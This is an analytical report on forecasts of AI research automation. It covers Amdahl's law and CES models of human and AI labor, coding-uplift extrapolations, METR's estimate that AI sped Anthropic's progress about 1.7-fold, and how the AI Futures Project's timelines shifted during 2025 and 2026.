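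The comparison shows that labor matters, but not that adding researchers would speed up research as much as removing them would slow it down. A taxi firm with 100 cars and 100 drivers loses most of its trips if 90 drivers leave, but gains few if it hires 900 more. AI companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, so their staff and chips may be more closely matched than the argument assumes. If so, extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

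Better researchers can also get more out of each chip. Another comment on Newman's post estimated that the median employee of an AI company is 10 times worse at using computing power than the best one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would be 10 × 10, or 100, times better than that employee. This result depends heavily on the estimated gap. By August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both put the ratio between top and median research taste at about 4, which would make the AI only 16 times better. Neither estimate comes from measuring researchers' results, and both calculations assume that taste keeps improving at the same rate far beyond the human range.

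### Training the weak spots

Companies can produce training tasks quickly. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. But a training environment needs a reliable check, and the skills that lag are mostly those for which checks are slow or disputed.

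Lifland expects these skills to improve along with coding. He argues that even a coding project becomes vague when it lasts for months. A programmer has to decide how to approach it and notice when the approach is failing, and no quick test can check those decisions. An AI that can complete months-long coding projects must therefore have learned some general judgment, which should help it with other work too.

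In his follow-up, Newman concluded that if Lifland is right, AI capabilities will become less uneven, but coding will also take longer to automate. On Lifland's account, a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general-purpose AI, and companies would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. On TASTE, which uses researchers' opinions as the standard, Claude Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the results fit the view that developers can train the kinds of taste they can check, and that other kinds improve more slowly.

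New weak spots may also appear. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, AI takes over some research activities, but people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may then move very fast but still depend on people. For example, a company whose agents run ten times as many experiments needs someone to work out which results to believe, which was a small task when there were few experiments.

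### Whether research comes before other jobs

AI companies have detailed records of their own work and can use them for training. They have far less data on how people run a factory or a hospital, so they could fully automate AI research and still need years to adapt the resulting systems to other fields. Newman illustrates how slow such learning can be with Waymo, Google's self-driving car project. Waymo parked idle cars next to two San Francisco apartment buildings, and the cars began honking at each other in the middle of the night, which apparently nobody had foreseen. AI research needs less of this kind of experience because most of the work takes place on computers the company owns.

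Greenblatt disagrees about the order in which fields will be automated. He expects a superhuman AI researcher to need roughly expert ability at everything except vision, and he expects most fields to be fully automated at about the same time, apart from physical tasks. If he is right, research will not be automated much earlier than other office work, because the same missing skills hold back both.

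The case for speed doesn't depend on this last step, since AI research could speed up a great deal whether or not other jobs changed first. The argument is weakest on how far easily produced code can make up for limited judgment and computing power. The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify this.

### How the AI Futures Model combines human and AI labor

The AI Futures Project's model covers three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the further improvement that follows. It first divides coding into many tasks of different difficulty. An AI can't do a given task at all until it reaches a certain level of general capability, and after that it does the task more and more efficiently. The labor that goes into task *i* is

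Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢCᵢ

Here *H*ᵢ is human labor, *C*ᵢ is the computing power that runs AIs on the task, and *η*ᵢ is how much labor each unit of that computing power supplies. Within one task, people and AIs are interchangeable. Across tasks they are not, and the model combines the tasks with

L = (average of Gᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, model the whole economy the same way, with machines and people interchangeable within each task and the tasks complementing one another. The parameter *ρ* measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At *ρ* = 1, the extra work makes up for the shortfall completely. As *ρ* falls toward minus infinity, the scarcest task alone determines the total, as in Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Model uses −2 by default, which allows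 only a little substitution.

Suppose AI makes half of the coding tasks instant, and all the programmers move to the other half. The remaining tasks now get twice as much labor, so *G* is 2 for them and effectively infinite for the instant ones. The average of G⁻² is half of 1/4, or 0.125, and *L* = 0.125^(−1/2), or 2.8. This is higher than the 2 given by Amdahl's law because it includes what the company gains by doing more of the instant tasks, for instance running many extra automatic tests to save people some debugging.

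The model then applies three adjustments:

- **Crowding.** Many workers in parallel get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of *L*. By this rule, 20 times as much coding labor makes coding only about 4.5 times faster.
- **Computing power.** A second CES function combines coding with the computing power available for experiments. Here *ρ* is about −0.155, so the two substitute for each other more easily than coding tasks do.
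- **Research taste.** The model multiplies the number of experiments by the average taste of whoever chooses them. AIs replace the people they surpass, so poor AI taste doesn't reduce the average, because people go on choosing.

The result is the company's research effort. More effort makes AI training more efficient, although each improvement takes more effort than the last. More efficient training produces better AIs, which can then do more of the tasks.

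In the model, the effect of uneven abilities therefore depends on where the weakness is. A weakness within coding slows progress a great deal, while weak research taste only means that progress relies on human taste. That seems reasonable as long as people can keep up with the agents. If agents finish 100 experiments a day, the people choosing the experiments may become the bottleneck, and multiplying by their taste would then overstate progress.

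The extent to which computing power limits progress remains very uncertain. One of the model's inputs is an estimate of how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor but no extra chips, and its 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. If the true figure is near 2, the best imaginable coding agents would only double the pace, and the case for delay would be largely right. Coding agents could produce most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* before AI had any research taste if the figure is near 201.

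Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast had predicted larger speedups from partial automation. It assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured by the logarithm of effective computing power, would provide the square root of the superhuman coder's speedup. If the full speedup were 5x, the halfway AI would provide √5, or about 2.2x. The AI Futures Project later concluded that this was too high, partly because of an error in its earlier model. Correcting this and accounting for diminishing returns to research delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by about two years, and including computing power for experiments delayed it by about one more.

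METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and doesn't rely on full coding automation or superhuman research taste. Its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. Persistent weak spots may therefore delay near-complete automation by years without preventing it.

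### From a 2x uplift to an automated coder

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a much simpler way to forecast the automated coder, which a company would value above its human software engineers. They extrapolate coding uplift, assuming that the excess over 1x (no change) grows exponentially:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

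Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂(19)). That is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Uplift reaches 3x after 5 months, 5x after 10, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20.

The doubling time has a large effect on the result. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5 partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. With the other two inputs fixed, the results are:

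| Doubling time | Time needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |

The starting point also matters, and nobody has measured current uplift well. If it was 1.2x in August 2026, the excess over 1x would have to grow 95-fold, which would take 33 months at the original doubling time.

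By Amdahl's law, a 2x uplift allows at most half of the engineers' original coding work to remain at human speed. The limit falls to 20% at 5x, 11% at 9x, and 5% at 20x. For uplift to follow this smooth curve, AI has to keep taking over the remaining work at a steady pace, although what remains is presumably the hardest to automate. If 10% of the work resisted automation, uplift would level off below 10x unless the company found a way to do without that work.

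The full AI Futures Model rules out such a permanent plateau by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Lifland and his colleagues make this assumption because they think it unrealistic that people would remain better at some tasks forever. That seems right over several decades, but even a two-year plateau would make the May 2028 forecast wrong.

The calculation also covers only the automated coder. A company could reach 20x in coding while people still chose every experiment, so the date for the superhuman AI researcher depends on research taste as well.

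### Observations that would favor each case

Toner and colleagues found that evidence rarely settles this disagreement, because each side can explain away what the other observes. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress thought better software tools would soon fix it. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect fast progress think the rest will follow sooner, while the others reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

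It therefore helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence for each side. Newman suggests looking at how uplift is spread across all research tasks and how much supervision people still provide. Toner and colleagues propose several more signs to look for inside AI companies.

| What to observe | Favors delay | Favors speed |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift by task | Large, but always on the same few tasks | Spreading to more kinds of task each year |
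| Coding and overall progress | Coding gets much faster but progress hardly changes | Both speed up together |
| Human work | People keep taking on new tasks that AI can't do | People supervise less, even on long projects |
| Computing power | People still design most of the large experiments | A growing share goes to experiments that AIs designed |
| Hiring | Companies replace junior engineers with more scientists | Companies need fewer scientists too |

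Comparing coding uplift with the overall pace of progress is probably the most informative comparison, because it tests Amdahl's law directly. If coding uplift went from 3x to 9x and the pace of progress stayed the same, something other than coding would be limiting progress. The comparison needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on how much code agents write or how many experiments they run, since both can rise without better results.

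The most recent evidence favors the view that uneven abilities speed the automation of research. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of so large an effect by then was less than 4%.

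## Measured acceleration at the laboratories and the forecasts since AI 2027

The estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate comes largely from one study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared its analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

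METR calls this access unprecedented, but it had limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

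### A faster rise on checkable tasks

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the composite Epoch Capabilities Index. The index measures the models that research produces, so it doesn't rise just because agents write more code or run more experiments. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since, almost twice as fast.

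| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. AECI may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

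The result also depends on whether the chart includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from moving to a larger kind of model happens once, while a steeper slope may continue.

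AECI consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, the kind that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves most directly. If a company's models began improving twice as fast at these tasks but no faster at choosing experiments, AECI would show the doubled pace, yet the company would be no closer to handing over the decisions that people still make. This is a real possibility because Claude Fable 5 did poorly at ranking research proposals. METR itself considers the link between AECI and broader, less defined work uncertain.

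The index could mislead even about checkable tasks. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks overfitting to benchmarks and an unusually slow period of growth at Anthropic beforehand could each have raised its estimate. The best models also score near the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer questions to tell them apart.

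### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current increase in the speed of progress. It had no decisive evidence for the figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

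The interviews suggest that AI helps researchers test more ideas. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two to code and run as experiments, and that he now tries more of them. Another gives agents ten ideas at once to implement and test. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

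A simple calculation turns METR's two estimates into the pace that AI alone would produce:

AI-driven pace = 1 + AI's share × (current pace − 1)

With a current pace of 1.9x and a share of 80%, this gives 1.72x, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's 1.7x. Changing either input changes the result a lot:

| Current pace | If AI causes 50% of the extra speed | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
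| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

A 1.7x speedup in overall progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7x uplift for researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the difference using the example of a doubling of overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. Better algorithms produce only part of AI progress, and the rest comes from more training compute. If algorithms produce half and the other half doesn't speed up, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
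2. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labor and chips matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the required uplift might be about 10x.

Her 10x is close to what Anthropic's staff believe. In informal Slack polls, they reported speedups of up to 12x in October 2026, though METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

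The economist-style model behind such estimates can also be used to question them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings, using a 7x speedup of researchers to explain them. He later decided that 7x was implausible. In the model he uses, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt,

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A company whose researchers work *u* times as fast with AI could give up a share *c* of its chips and still break even when

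u^0.55 × (1 − c)^0.45 = 1

For *u* = 7, *c* is 91%. Anthropic would therefore have to prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI models. Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to have the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Setting *c* to 30% gives an uplift of only 1.34x, which in Tadepalli's calculation speeds up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

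The comparison understates OpenAI's total gain from AI, because OpenAI asked about the gain over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2x. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher than 1.3x. But even 2x is far below the 4x to 9x in Cotra's calculation, so either Anthropic gets much more from AI than OpenAI does, or something other than AI explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

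Growth in experiment compute is the most likely explanation for the acceleration other than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not do so for experiment compute. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model predicts a 1.24x pace even with no change in AI's help. Anthropic would also have good reason to expand it, because faster researchers can use more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), this adjustment reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%.

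That argument assumes that Anthropic did the sensible thing, and the public can't check whether it did. It also gives no reason to doubt the acceleration itself. If AI made the extra chips worth using, AI is indirectly responsible for some of their effect. Still, the distinction between AI's effect and the chips' effect matters for the future, because a company can start thousands more agents much faster than it can add the chips to test all their ideas.

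### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

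The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Anyone can see the AECI scores and fit them differently, as dprkay did. The 80% guess depends much more on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR may well have strong private reasons for it, but it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon, and contrasts them with the data OpenAI has published.

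METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic thought they probably had not.

### Five forecasts in nineteen months

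The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later since it published *AI 2027*. Most of its published median dates are for automating coding, which comes before automating research as a whole.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Smaller expected speedups before full automation |
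| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The first four rows give medians, the dates by which each forecaster thought there was a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. The original scenario's 2027 was a mode, the single most likely year. A median can be much later than a mode when a forecaster allows for long delays. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070.

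Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander suggested there that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

Most of the December 2025 shift to later dates came from the project's corrections to its model. The first two rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestone changed from superhuman coder to automated coder.

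By April 2026, agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted METR's new task suite and added results for newer models. Both forecasters had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

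In August, Lifland and colleagues reduced their dependence on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would have or whether the doubling time would keep shrinking. They added two methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder needs. The rest of the model is the same for all three, so they could agree even if it contained an error.

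Halstead's August median for the automated coder was January 2029, between the other two forecasters' medians. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. They also urged companies to pause or slow down, so the condition is one they hope will fail. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. Several methods contributed to the forecast:

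| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7x AI-driven pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
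| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is also the least robust. The project runs its model many times with different assumptions, and in August fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs reached 1.7x by November. Keeping only those runs selects assumptions that he had considered extreme. If the true AI-driven pace is 1.3x, those are the wrong runs to keep. Also requiring a 1.2x pace in May 2026 moves the date later, because it excludes runs in which AI's contribution grew unusually fast.

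The other methods don't depend on AI speeding up research any further, and all but one still point to 2027. This makes the forecast more robust than the February date alone would suggest. But several of them rely on data from Anthropic, so an error about that company would affect more than one estimate.

Mathematical results had little visible role in these revisions. None of the main reasons the project gives for them is a contest score or a proof. The first revision after the olympiad gold medals of July 2025 moved the forecasts later. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came ten days after the November forecast, too late to influence it. Mathematics may have had an indirect effect through general capability indexes, which usually include mathematics benchmarks, but only as one of several kinds of checkable task.

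### Behind the scenario and ahead of it

The project has also compared events with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on track.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule, mostly because the project had lowered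 its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August. The scenario had come out 16 months earlier, so at that pace events had covered 11 to 14 months of it and were two to five months behind. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

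The grade averages many predictions about benchmarks, money and computing power, and reflects everything that happened since April 2025, while the November figure covers only how much AI was speeding up progress at that moment. So a company's models can be somewhat less capable than the scenario predicted and still help its researchers more than predicted.

The grade is also based on results that anyone can look up, while the five-month figure depends on METR's estimates for Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, the project used a model to reproduce the scenario's general trend and found that AI would raise the overall pace to 1.7x in about April 2027. If the pace had really reached 1.7x by early November 2026, that would be five months early.

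A direct reading of the scenario suggests that Anthropic was roughly on schedule in November rather than five months ahead. The scenario's research multiplier covers only algorithms, which produce about half of progress, so an overall pace of 1.7x corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4x (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7). The scenario has a multiplier of 3x in January 2027, so it must pass 2.4x before then. The April date is probably later because better algorithms improve a model only after the company has used them in a training run, a delay that the project added to its model in August. The five-month lead therefore depends on the length of that delay as well as on METR's 80% guess.

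Uplift was one of the measures that lagged in February, so even being on schedule would be a large change. If AI-driven acceleration was 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, the extra speed more than tripled in six months, from 20% to 70%. Some of the apparent jump may come from the switch from the project's own estimates to METR's.

### Later dates from other forecasters

Some forecasters accept much of METR's evidence but expect a slower timeline. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

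OpenAI's plan is also slower. Its goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision, which is a lower standard than an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research team. A company's target isn't a forecast, since managers may pick a date they are confident of meeting or one that pushes their staff. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that leaders of AI companies have recently been only slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months, so OpenAI's date could slip in the same way.

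Naam objects to the 2027 forecast because agents at OpenAI and Google still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours. His data is good evidence against assuming that every leading company is moving as fast as METR thinks Anthropic is. But little of it comes from Anthropic, so it can't show that METR is wrong about Anthropic.

Tadepalli draws a related conclusion from Google DeepMind, that AI help does not yet decide which company leads the field. DeepMind's published results on research automation resemble OpenAI's more than METR's description of Anthropic, yet its public models had recently caught up with those of both companies. If AI help were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive, but DeepMind may have caught up for other reasons, and its internal models may still lag.

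The widest disagreement is over a broader milestone, an AI better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028, but Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely.

Recent forecasting errors give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd found that superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts or company leaders had. But 18 months of such errors are weak evidence of when AI will reach a milestone this broad.

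Much of the disagreement is about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to this broader AI. The AI Futures Project expects the AI researcher to develop it quickly by doing more AI research. People who expect a long delay doubt that AI research can supply the data that other occupations require. As Tadepalli points out, METR studied only the speed of AI research at one company, so its findings give neither side much reason to change its view of that step.
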